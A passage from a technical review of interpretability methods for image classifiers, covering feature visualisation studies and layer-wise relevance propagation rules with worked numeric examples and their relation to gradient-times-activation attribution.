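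Even there, a measure computed one unit at a time can miss how units work together. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units where the class is "yes" if exactly one of them is on. Each unit alone may reveal nothing about the class, so ranking by mutual information would put both at the bottom, even though together they determine the class completely.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead of removing units. They added a term to the loss that encouraged or discouraged selectivity in all hidden feature maps. Discouraging it raised one network's test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every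 network they tried.

Networks can therefore classify well without very selective units. But this doesn't show which units matter in an ordinary network, because a network trained to avoid selectivity may solve the task differently. If an ordinary network relies on a selective unit, removing that unit can still hurt its performance.

Class selectivity also captures fewer kinds of preference than a feature visualisation can reveal. A unit that detects vertical edges has a clear preference, but it may respond to images from almost every class. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, who found that removing units with a strong preference for one orientation harmed accuracy more than removing units with a weak preference. Morcos and colleagues didn't measure preferences for features such as orientation, and they acknowledged that their conclusion might not extend to such features.

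### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest responses?

Activation maximisation shows only the top of a unit's range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect this leaves out. They set each feature map of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to zero in turn. For every image in the ImageNet validation set, they combined the changes in accuracy and loss into one number and ignored its sign. They then ordered the images by the map's average output and calculated how much of its total effect came from the images at the top:

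| Images with the highest output | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

In the first layer, the top 10% of images account for close to 10% of the effect, as they would if every image contributed equally. In the last layers, strong responses matter much more than average ones, but even there the top 100 images account for only 2% of the effect. MILAN, an automatic method for describing units, uses only the top 15 images.

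A unit's weaker responses may also have a different cause from its strongest ones. One feature map near the end of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Activation maximisation would probably show only the snow. The prediction gradient can be calculated at the map's actual output on each photograph, so it can include both roles.

### Can people use the pictures to predict a unit?

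If a feature visualisation explains a unit, it should help people predict how the unit will respond to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Participants saw reference images for a feature map, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either synthetic images, made with a popular method from Olah and colleagues (2017), or the photographs that produced the map's most extreme outputs.

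In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% of the time with photographs. People shown neither did little better than the 50% expected by chance. Participants were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic pictures. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people again did better with photographs, and experts did no better than other people. Hand-picking feature maps that seemed easy to interpret made no significant difference.

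The synthetic pictures contained useful information, but looking up real examples worked better. The task was also fairly easy, because one of the two new photographs came from the top of the map's range and the other from the bottom.

A defender of feature visualisation could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable for this task, but the task doesn't test the main claim made for synthetic pictures, that they isolate the cause of a response. Someone could choose the right photograph by recognising a dog, without knowing whether the unit responds to its eyes or its whole face.

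Zimmermann and colleagues tested that claim in their 2021 experiment. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's output most and the other where it reduced the output least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. If the reference pictures reveal the cause of the response, people should be able to tell which square hides it.

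The experiment used 323 online participants and two of the researchers. The online participants were right about 68% of the time with synthetic pictures and 66% to 67% of the time with other kinds of references, including ordinary photographs. With no references, they were right 60% of the time. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would be right 63% of the time. The researchers did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants.

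Synthetic pictures therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Showing five photographs and four synthetic pictures together, a combination many researchers recommend, didn't improve the result. The test was limited because a large square can't isolate a small feature, and in some pairs the two copies produced similar outputs. People tended to do better when the difference in output was larger.

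### When a maximum misleads

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a network processes synthetic pictures the same way as photographs. They generated a picture for each class in the last layer of Inception V1, where the meaning of every unit is known. They then ran the pictures through the network and compared the outputs of each earlier layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and two of different classes would score 0.

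For about the first two-thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. A synthetic picture can therefore activate the right class unit while activating mostly different earlier units from a photograph, which makes it a poor guide to which earlier units the network uses to recognise real cats. The test covered only class units in one network, so it doesn't show that pictures made to activate hidden units fail in the same way.

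Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which the pictures had nothing to do with how units respond to photographs, with little or no loss of accuracy. This is possible because a function's maximum reveals little about its other values. Take two units with two input pixels, each between 0 and 1:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. Activation maximisation therefore gives the same picture for both units. But if only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The picture doesn't show which pixel matters more to either unit.

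Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this for neural networks. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest outputs and the images that produce them. If they guess the midpoint of those outputs for any other image, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. Without further knowledge of the network, no way of interpreting the images can guarantee a smaller error. The proof covers only the worst case, however, and people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did much better than chance on an actual network.

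Supporters of feature visualisation don't claim that the pictures are enough. Olah and colleagues considered it one of the most promising approaches, but they wrote in 2017, in a passage quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues also think the pictures are useful, but recommend using them to explore a network and not to confirm a conclusion, and always alongside other methods such as examples from the dataset. For instance, a picture might suggest that a feature map in a face classifier detects spectacles. A researcher could then compare photographs of the same people with and without spectacles to check whether the map's output changes, and remove the map to find out whether the classifier needs it.

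## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide a score among units and pixels?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives units and pixels scores that can be ranked, which activation maximisation does not. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

### Conservation and the backward pass

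The share of the class score that a unit or pixel receives is its relevance, R. LRP requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. For a class score f(x),

f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (first layer) = Σ R (pixels)

The backward pass gives the chosen class a relevance equal to its score and all other classes zero. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it. Those units add up the amounts they receive and divide their totals in the same way, and this repeats layer by layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

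Conservation alone doesn't determine how to divide the score. Suppose a linear classifier adds contributions of 5 and −3 to get a score of 2. Dividing the score in proportion to their absolute sizes gives relevances of 1.25 and 0.75, which add up to 2 but make both inputs look like evidence for the class. Relevances of 5 and −3 also add up to 2, and the negative value marks the input that counts against the class. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they define LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy.

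The rules of layer-wise relevance propagation divide relevance using the contributions from the forward pass. If unit i has output a_i and feeds unit j with weight w_ij, its contribution is z_ij = a_i w_ij. The contributions to unit j, plus its bias, add up to z_j. The rules don't use the slope of the activation function, so a saturated tanh unit can still pass relevance to earlier units even though it blocks the prediction gradient from reaching them.

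### What the rules do with negative contributions

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

If z_j is positive, a negative contribution receives a negative share. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the shares can become very large.

The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

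R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

It shrinks positive and negative shares by the same factor, so some relevance disappears.

The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. With z⁺ standing for a contribution if it is positive and for zero otherwise, the rule is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ z_kj⁺) · R_j

Negative contributions still receive negative relevance, but less of it as γ grows.

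The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among the positive contributions and the negative ones, z⁻:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻) R_j, with α − β = 1

With α = 2 and β = 1, positive contributions share twice the unit's relevance and negative ones share −1 times it. With α = 1 and β = 0, known as the positive-only rule or z⁺ rule, negative contributions receive nothing.

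For example, take a unit with a relevance of 6 and no bias. Its inputs A, B and C have outputs of 2, 1 and 2 and weights of 2, 2 and −2, so they contribute 4, 2 and −4, which add up to 2. The rules divide the relevance like this:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12 | 6 | −12 | 6 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 8 | 4 | −8 | 4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | 4 | −6 | 6 |
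| Positive-only | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

For the same network and image, C is as influential as A under the basic rule but irrelevant under the positive-only rule. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* recommends α = 2 and β = 1 partly because they produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps".

Biases also receive relevance. With a bias of 1, the unit's sum would be 3, and the basic rule would give A, B and C relevances of 8, 4 and −8. These add up to 4, so the bias absorbs the remaining 2. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) measured this effect in VGG-16 on 200 photographs. Under the basic rule, biases absorbed 92% of the class score on average, so the pixel relevances added up to only a small part of it. Under the positive-only rule, biases absorbed only 16% on average.

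The basic rule was also the least stable. Adding extremely faint noise to the photographs typically changed its maps by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% for the positive-only rule. One cause is a ReLU unit whose contributions sum to zero, such as 4, 2 and −6. A tiny change in the image can raise the unit's output just above zero. The unit's relevance is then tiny too, but the rule divides by that tiny output, so the inputs suddenly receive large relevances that cancel one another.

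### Deep Taylor decomposition

Conservation alone does not justify choosing one rule over another. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* outlines an argument for the positive-only rule in ReLU networks. The argument, called deep Taylor decomposition, applies a linear approximation to one unit at a time instead of to the whole network.

The argument assumes that a unit's relevance is its output multiplied by a positive constant. The unit in the example has an output of 2 and a relevance of 6, so the constant is 3. The method then finds a reference point where the relevance is almost zero by shrinking all inputs with positive contributions by the same proportion until the unit is about to switch off. A and B together contribute 6 and have to fall to 4, so each loses a third. A's contribution falls by 4/3 and B's by 2/3. Multiplying these falls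 by 3 gives A a relevance of 4 and B a relevance of 2, as the positive-only rule does.

For the method to continue to the layer below, A's relevance must also equal A's output times a constant, which is only approximately true. The paper argues that the supposed constant depends very weakly on A's own output because it involves sums over many other units, but in a small network it can change a lot. A has a relevance of 4 and an output of 2, so its constant is 2. If A's output alone falls to 4/3, the positive-only rule gives it a relevance of about 1.14, and the constant falls to about 0.86.

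The result also depends on the reference point. If the method shrinks only A until the unit switches off, A receives all 6 and B receives nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore derives the positive-only rule from one reasonable choice of reference point, but it doesn't rule out others.

Gibaru and Nyiri derive the rules differently. They choose reference shares, such as the positive contributions, and look for the division of relevance that stays closest to them while conserving the total. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which compares two sets of proportions. Using positive contributions as the reference gives the positive-only rule, and using signed contributions gives the basic rule. This puts the rules in one framework, but someone still has to choose the reference.

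### From units to feature maps

Adding up the signed relevance over a feature map gives the map's share of the class score, apart from what biases absorb. Unlike the Frobenius norm in the 2015 method, this sum doesn't automatically grow with the number of positions, because every layer divides the same total.

Maps from different layers are still difficult to compare. The face network's layers have 5, 8 and 10 maps. If relevance were conserved exactly, the average map in each layer would receive 20%, 12.5% and 10% of it respectively, so a ranking of all 23 maps would favour the first layer. Ranking each layer separately avoids this problem.

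### Different layers and equivalent networks

Researchers often use different rules in different layers. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), such combinations produce maps that reflect the model's behaviour better than any single rule does. LRP results are therefore hard to reproduce or compare unless researchers report the rule used in each layer.

Pixels often need a rule of their own. A black pixel with a value of 0 contributes nothing, so the rules above give it no relevance, even if the network depends on a dark pupil. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use a rule that includes the lowest and highest possible pixel values, l and h. It replaces each contribution with

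x_i w_ij − l · w_ij⁺ − h · w_ij⁻

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a black pixel with a weight of −2 counts as 2, because making it brighter would lower the unit's sum. A black pixel with a weight of 2 counts as 0.

The relevance an input receives can also depend on how a network carries out a calculation. Suppose two inputs, x and y, both equal 1. One ReLU unit computes x + y, another computes x, and the class score is the first minus the second. The score equals y, so x has no effect on it. The positive-only rule ignores the subtraction, gives all the relevance to the unit that computes x + y, and divides it equally between x and y. The same rule would give x no relevance in a network that computed y directly. The basic rule gives x zero relevance in both networks, because x's positive and negative shares cancel in the first.

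Batch normalisation causes a common version of this problem. Once training is over, it multiplies the sum z from a convolution by a fixed scale s and adds a fixed shift t:

y = s z + t

The normalisation layer can be merged into the convolution by multiplying the convolution's weights by s and replacing its bias b with s b + t. This merging, one form of canonisation, leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the relevances.

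If three inputs contribute 4, 2 and −8 to a convolution, its output is −2. Normalisation with a scale of −1 and a shift of 0 changes this to 2. When the two layers are separate, the positive-only rule passes all the relevance through the normalisation and then divides it between the first two inputs, even though the negative scale means that they lower the final value. After canonisation, the contributions are −4, −2 and 8, and the rule correctly gives all the relevance to the third input. The basic rule gives the same relevances with or without canonisation.

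### Weak dependence on the chosen class

Standard LRP starts with the score of one class and ignores the others. Iwana and colleagues point out that a unit can therefore receive a lot of relevance for a class even if it supports another class just as strongly.

An earlier fix, contrastive LRP, gives the other classes negative starting values. If the chosen class has a score of 2 and there are two others, the starting values are 2, −1 and −1. But this method penalises every other class equally, whether or not the image contains anything like it.

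Iwana and colleagues' softmax-gradient LRP makes the penalty depend on the predicted probabilities. For a chosen class t and any other class k, it starts with

R_t = p_t(1 − p_t)
R_k = −p_t p_k

If the class probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the first class is the target, the starting values are about 0.22, −0.16 and −0.06. The second class has the most negative value because it is the more probable of the two non-target classes.

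These starting values are the derivatives of the chosen class's probability with respect to the class scores. The prediction gradient has the same values at this point in its backward pass. Below the output layer, softmax-gradient LRP divides relevance mainly with the positive-only rule, while the prediction gradient multiplies by weights and slopes. The starting values always add up to zero, so softmax-gradient LRP no longer divides the class score into parts.

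Iwana and colleagues tested softmax-gradient LRP with VGG-16 on 50,000 images. They found the most relevant pixel for the correct class, covered a patch around it and measured the drop in that class's probability. Softmax-gradient LRP caused a larger drop than standard or contrastive LRP for every patch size from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM, a pixel-map method that combines gradients with feature maps, caused a slightly larger drop than softmax-gradient LRP for patches of 5 × 5 or more.

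They repeated the test for the second most probable class, which often corresponds to another object in the image. Softmax-gradient LRP did best for every patch size. Covering the pixel that standard LRP scored as most relevant increased the probability of the second class, probably because the pixel lay on the main object. But softmax-gradient LRP worked poorly when an object filled the whole image and when the target was only a small part of the image, such as chocolate sauce among other food.

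### Why positive-only maps converge

Changing the starting values doesn't change how relevance spreads through the layers below. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that the positive-only rule gradually erases information about where the relevance started.

Imagine several layers with two units each. Every unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. Two classes start with all their relevance in different units:

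| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the two classes have nearly the same relevances. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long chain of non-negative shares converges in this way. In the limit, the later layers can change only the size or overall sign of a pixel map, not its pattern, even though they determine the predicted class.

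Negative shares can keep the classes easy to tell apart. If every unit passes 2 times its relevance to the unit below it and −1 times to the other, the total is conserved. After two layers, class 1 has relevances of 5 and −4, and class 2 has −4 and 5. However, these large opposing values may also explain why maps with strong negative relevance tend to look noisy.

Sixt and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images. They replaced the relevances in one layer with random values, continued the backward pass and checked how similar the results became. The results converged under the positive-only rule and under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Much larger values of α and β prevented convergence but produced noisy maps. VGG-16's positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same image.

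Convergence is fastest in fully connected layers, where every unit can mix relevance from all the others. Convolutions connect only nearby positions, so they mix relevance more slowly. Even a combination of different rules converged considerably on ResNet-50. The basic rule doesn't converge, because in networks with only linear layers, ReLU and max pooling, the rule is equivalent to gradient times activation.

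*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps represent the input information a network uses in its decision. This would explain why a map can outline an object clearly while hardly changing between classes. But accepting this explanation means dropping the claim that the map ranks pixels by how much they support the chosen class.

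The objection is weaker for units near the output, because their relevance has passed through fewer layers. It still applies if those layers are fully connected and use the positive-only rule, as the three layers after VGG-16's last convolution might. Unit scores may therefore be more informative than a pixel map that barely depends on the class, but each layer has to be checked separately.

### New rules since 2025

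Recent work has focused on conservation and stability. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) relaxes conservation by requiring the total relevance to be correct only up to a multiplying factor. This avoids dividing by small values except at the skip connections of ResNets. A common factor doesn't affect rankings within an image, but the relevances no longer add up to the class score.

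Their 2026 paper points out that the alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only if a unit has both positive and negative contributions. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 12 and receives three contributions, all positive, of 2, 1 and 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the rule passes down 24, because there are no negative contributions to balance the doubled positive share. The corrected rule divides the 12 among only the contributions that exist, giving 6, 3 and 3.

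The corrected rule also allows α and β to differ between units. In one version, a unit's α is its output divided by the largest output in its layer, and the remaining share goes to its negative contributions. Unlike in the usual alpha-beta rule, this share is positive. With α = 0.5, the earlier unit with contributions of 4, 2 and −4 would split its relevance of 6 into 2, 1 and 3. C, which contributes −4, would receive the most relevance even though it lowers the unit's output, so a high value no longer means that an input supports the class.

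Sinkhorn relevance propagation, another new method, considers the forward contributions in all layers together. Suppose one input feeds two hidden units equally, and these contribute 4 and 1 to a class score of 5. The positive-only rule passes relevances of 4 and 1 through the two units. The Sinkhorn method balances this 4-to-1 ratio against the equal split in the layer below and passes 3.33 and 1.67. Multiplying a hidden unit's output by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but it changes the relevances from the Sinkhorn method, though not those from the positive-only rule.

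Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules by blurring 16 × 16-pixel patches, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. The gap between the two resulting curves shows how well a map separates important regions from unimportant ones. The VGG-16 results, along with the rank correlation between pixel maps for the two most probable classes, were:

| Rule | Gap (higher is better) | Correlation between classes | Time per image |
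|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.053 | 0.76 | 0.11 s |
| Positive-only | 0.431 | 1.00 | 0.16 s |
| Corrected alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.431 | 1.00 | 0.26 s |
| α from unit output | 0.419 | 1.00 | 0.24 s |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | 1.00 | 22 s |
| Random map | −0.001 | – | – |

The new rules don't improve on the positive-only rule here, and they don't solve the problem of class dependence. The correlations use the absolute values of the relevances and cover only 50 photographs, but they agree with what Sixt and colleagues found. The table also shows that a map can do well in a blurring test by finding the main object, even if it reveals little about why the network chose one class over another. The basic rule's maps depend more on the class but do badly in the test, partly because their positive and negative values cancel within each patch.

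The corrections matter more for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden outputs can be negative. The standard positive-only rule typically lost 45% of the class score because some units had no positive contributions. Corrected alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1 conserved the total, but the absolute relevances of the pixels typically added up to 21 times the class score. Setting α from unit outputs gave the largest gap in the blurring test, 0.249, compared with 0.216 for a corrected positive-only rule.

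### Choosing examples by relevance

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) combines LRP with example images to show which feature maps matter to a prediction and what they detect. Concept relevance propagation runs the usual backward pass to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but the selected feature maps to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to the prediction through those maps.

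To show what a map detects, Achtibat and colleagues choose photographs that make it highly relevant to a class. This is relevance maximisation. It ranks photographs by the map's total relevance instead of its total activation:

T(x) = Σ_i R_i(x)

where the sum runs over the positions in the map. A photograph that activates the map strongly won't rank highly if the later layers make no use of the response for that class.

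Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The watermark received relevance in VGG-16 with batch normalisation, and they looked for the feature maps responsible. The photographs that activated these maps most strongly suggested that the maps detect white strokes. The photographs in which the maps were most relevant showed white strokes in written characters, which pointed much more directly to the watermark.

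They then set the 20 maps most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. These maps had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still recognise it without them. Map 361, one of the 20, was also relevant to classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs often contain similar watermarks. But the network also used this map for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it permanently could harm legitimate predictions.

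Another case shows that similar activations don't imply similar roles. Four maps in the same network all responded to buttons or keys. For a photograph of a laptop, the map for typical keyboard layouts had positive relevance and two maps for round buttons had negative relevance. For a remote control, the signs were reversed. Neither a ranking by average activation nor the unsigned convolutional gradient of 2015 would show this difference, but a signed prediction gradient could in principle.

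Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could use these explanations. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around images and another to ignore it, then asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Each group of 25 people saw one type of explanation. People who saw the concept heatmaps and relevance-chosen examples correctly recognised an effect 89% of the time and ruled one out 73% of the time. The next best method, Grad-CAM, scored 75% and 53%. Participants knew in advance which flaw to look for, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered it themselves. They also saw the heatmaps and examples together, so the study can't show how much the choice of examples helped.

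Choosing example photographs by relevance has its own biases. LRP has more relevance to distribute in photographs with high class scores, so these can rank highly even if the map's share of the score is ordinary. Changing the LRP rule can also change which photographs are selected.

Gibaru and Nyiri reverse the procedure by starting from a region of the image and finding the units that contribute to its relevance. They multiply each unit's relevance by the fraction of it that ends up in the region. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 3 and two-thirds of it goes to a dog's head, the unit contributes 2 to the head. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, mostly through different feature maps.

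## When do the formulas agree, and when must they rank units differently?

LRP, the prediction gradient and gradient times activation all use the same weights and outputs. If the network is small enough, a hand calculation can show where they differ.

### Four units and one class score

Suppose four units feed a class score directly, with no bias, and have no effect on any other class:

| Unit | Output | Weight | Output × weight | Positive-only relevance |
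|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.47 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to a score of 2.2. The derivative of the score with respect to a unit's output is the unit's weight. The prediction gradient multiplies all four weights by the same softmax factor, so it ranks the units in the same order as their weights.

Ranking the units by the size of the gradient gives the order D, B, C, A. Ranking them by activation gives the exact reverse, A, C, B, D, so the rank correlation is −1. Ranking them by the size of gradient times activation gives A, B, C, D, which has a correlation of −0.8 with the gradient ranking and 0.8 with the activation ranking. D comes first by gradient because the score would rise fastest if D's output rose, and last by the other two measures because it is off for this image.

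Setting a unit to zero lowers the score by its output times its weight, and the basic LRP rule gives the unit the same amount. Ancona and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for any linear model, and that integrated gradients with a zero baseline also give the same values. They also found that all the methods they compared gave equivalent results on a near-linear model, a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or not. The positive-only rule differs even for a linear model. It gives C and D the same relevance of 0, although removing C would raise the score by 0.8 and removing D would change nothing.

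These rankings use absolute values. If the signs are kept, C comes last by both gradient and contribution, and the correlation between those two rankings rises from −0.8 to 0.2. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the researchers kept the signs.

The gradient ranking also depends on the arbitrary scale of ReLU units. If A is a ReLU unit, rescaling it to an output of 0.4 and a weight of 5 leaves every prediction unchanged but moves A from last to first in that ranking. The correlation between gradient and contribution rises from −0.8 to 0.4, while A's gradient times activation stays at 2. This rescaling doesn't work for a tanh unit, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, so the gradient ranking was less arbitrary in the 2015 face network than it would be in a ReLU network.

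Units in a real classifier usually affect several classes. A unit that supports every class equally has no effect on the probabilities. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this by subtracting a unit's average outgoing weight across the classes from each of its weights, so weights of 3, 3 and 0 become 1, 1 and −2. The prediction gradient makes a similar correction automatically, with an average weighted by the predicted probabilities.

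### Why basic LRP equals gradient times activation

Basic LRP and gradient times activation also agree in a ReLU network of any depth if each bias absorbs its share of the relevance. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gave another proof later that year. The argument works backwards one layer at a time.

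Let S be the class score, a_j the output of unit j and g_j the derivative ∂S/∂a_j. The claim is that every unit's relevance is

R_j = a_j g_j

In the last hidden layer, unit j contributes a_j w_j to the score S. The basic rule gives the unit a fraction a_j w_j / S of the total relevance S, so its relevance is a_j w_j. Since w_j is the derivative of the score with respect to a_j, relevance in this layer equals activation times gradient, as claimed.

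Suppose the claim holds in some layer, and let z_j be the sum that enters unit j of that layer, including its bias. The basic rule gives unit i in the layer below a relevance of

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · a_j g_j

If unit j is on, its ReLU makes a_j equal to z_j. The two cancel and leave a_i w_ij g_j. If unit j is off, a_j is 0 and the term disappears. The result is

R_i = a_i Σ_{j on} w_ij g_j

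A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so by the chain rule this sum is the derivative of S with respect to a_i. So the claim also holds in the layer below, and repeating this step extends it to the pixels. Max pooling doesn't change this, because both methods pass everything to the unit with the largest output.

If the condition about biases fails, the formulas can rank units differently. Suppose unit P contributes 2 to a ReLU unit with no bias, and unit Q contributes 1 to a second ReLU unit with a bias of 3. Both ReLU units feed the class score with a weight of 1. Gradient times activation is 2 for P and 1 for Q. But if LRP ignored the biases when dividing relevance, Q would receive the second ReLU unit's whole relevance of 4 and rank above P. Kindermans and colleagues avoid this by treating each bias as the weight from an extra input that always equals 1.

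The proof also helps explain the instability that Gibaru and Nyiri measured in the basic rule. When a ReLU unit switches on, its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so gradient times activation for its inputs jumps too. Calculating the product directly avoids dividing by a tiny number, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, but it doesn't remove the jump.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object that LRP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. But by the proof, the basic rule gives both networks the same pixel relevances if they use only ReLU and max pooling, because networks that compute the same function have the same gradient at every pixel.

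Two formulas can agree on a ranking that suits one purpose but not another. Suppose unit E detects a signal plus some noise, unit F detects only the noise, and the class score is E − F. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, E contributes 4 and F contributes −3. F carries no information about the class, but its contribution is large in magnitude because the network uses it to cancel the noise in E. Someone looking for evidence of the class would want F ranked near the bottom, while someone deciding which units to keep would want it near the top.

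Kindermans and colleagues argue that the basic rule assumes the input has no noise. They added noise to handwritten digits and examined explanations from a small ReLU network. The basic rule's maps were crisp for clean digits but got worse as the noise increased, while the plain gradient's maps stayed fairly stable. The difference arises because the basic rule multiplies by the input, which brings the noise into the explanation. They describe this evaluation as preliminary.

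### Why the result fails for tanh

The proof needs a_j to equal z_j when a unit is on, which isn't true for tanh. Ancona and colleagues show that, for any activation function f, basic LRP still multiplies each unit's output by a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces every slope f′(z). *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes attribution software, also restricts the equivalence to networks with only ReLU activations.

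For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. If the sum entering a unit is z = 2, the average slope is tanh(2)/2 = 0.48 and the local slope is 1 − tanh²(2) = 0.07. LRP therefore passes almost seven times as much through this unit as gradient times activation does, and more than 46 times as much through two such units in a row.

This can reverse a ranking. In the following example, units P and Q both have an output of 1, and each is the only input to a different tanh unit. P's weight is 2 and Q's is 0.5. The tanh units feed the class score with weights of 1:

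| Unit | Gradient times activation | Basic LRP | Drop in score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Q | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

LRP matches removal here because each tanh unit has only one input and tanh(0) = 0. Gradient times activation ranks Q first because P's tanh unit is nearly saturated.

In Lo and colleagues' face network, basic LRP equals the class-score gradient times activation only for the 20 units that feed the class scores directly, because there is no further tanh between those units and the scores. The 23 feature maps lower down do have a tanh in between, so the two quantities would not simply be equal there.

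LRP is less suitable for activation functions that aren't zero at zero. When z is 0.01, the sigmoid is about 0.5, so the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, although the local slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the basic rule, with a small stabilising term, failed to give meaningful results in networks with sigmoid units or with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. They suggest that the large ratios concentrate the scores on a few inputs.

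### The origin of gradient times activation

The product of gradient and activation is much older than LRP. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, used it to find units that they could trim from a network. They defined the "relevance" of a unit as the increase in error when it is missing:

ρ_i = E_without i − E_with i

Measuring this for every unit is slow, so they looked for an estimate. They imagined a gate α_i on the unit's output:

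o_j = f(Σ_i w_ji α_i o_i)

The unit works normally when α_i is 1 and disappears when it is 0. Mozer and Smolensky took the slope of the error at α_i = 1 and assumed that it stayed the same all the way to 0:

ρ_i ≈ −∂E/∂α_i

The error E depends on the gate α_i and the output o_i only through their product, so ∂E/∂α_i equals o_i · ∂E/∂o_i when the gate is fully open. Their estimate is therefore gradient times activation, using the error instead of the class score. Molchanov and colleagues later derived the same estimate for whole feature maps.

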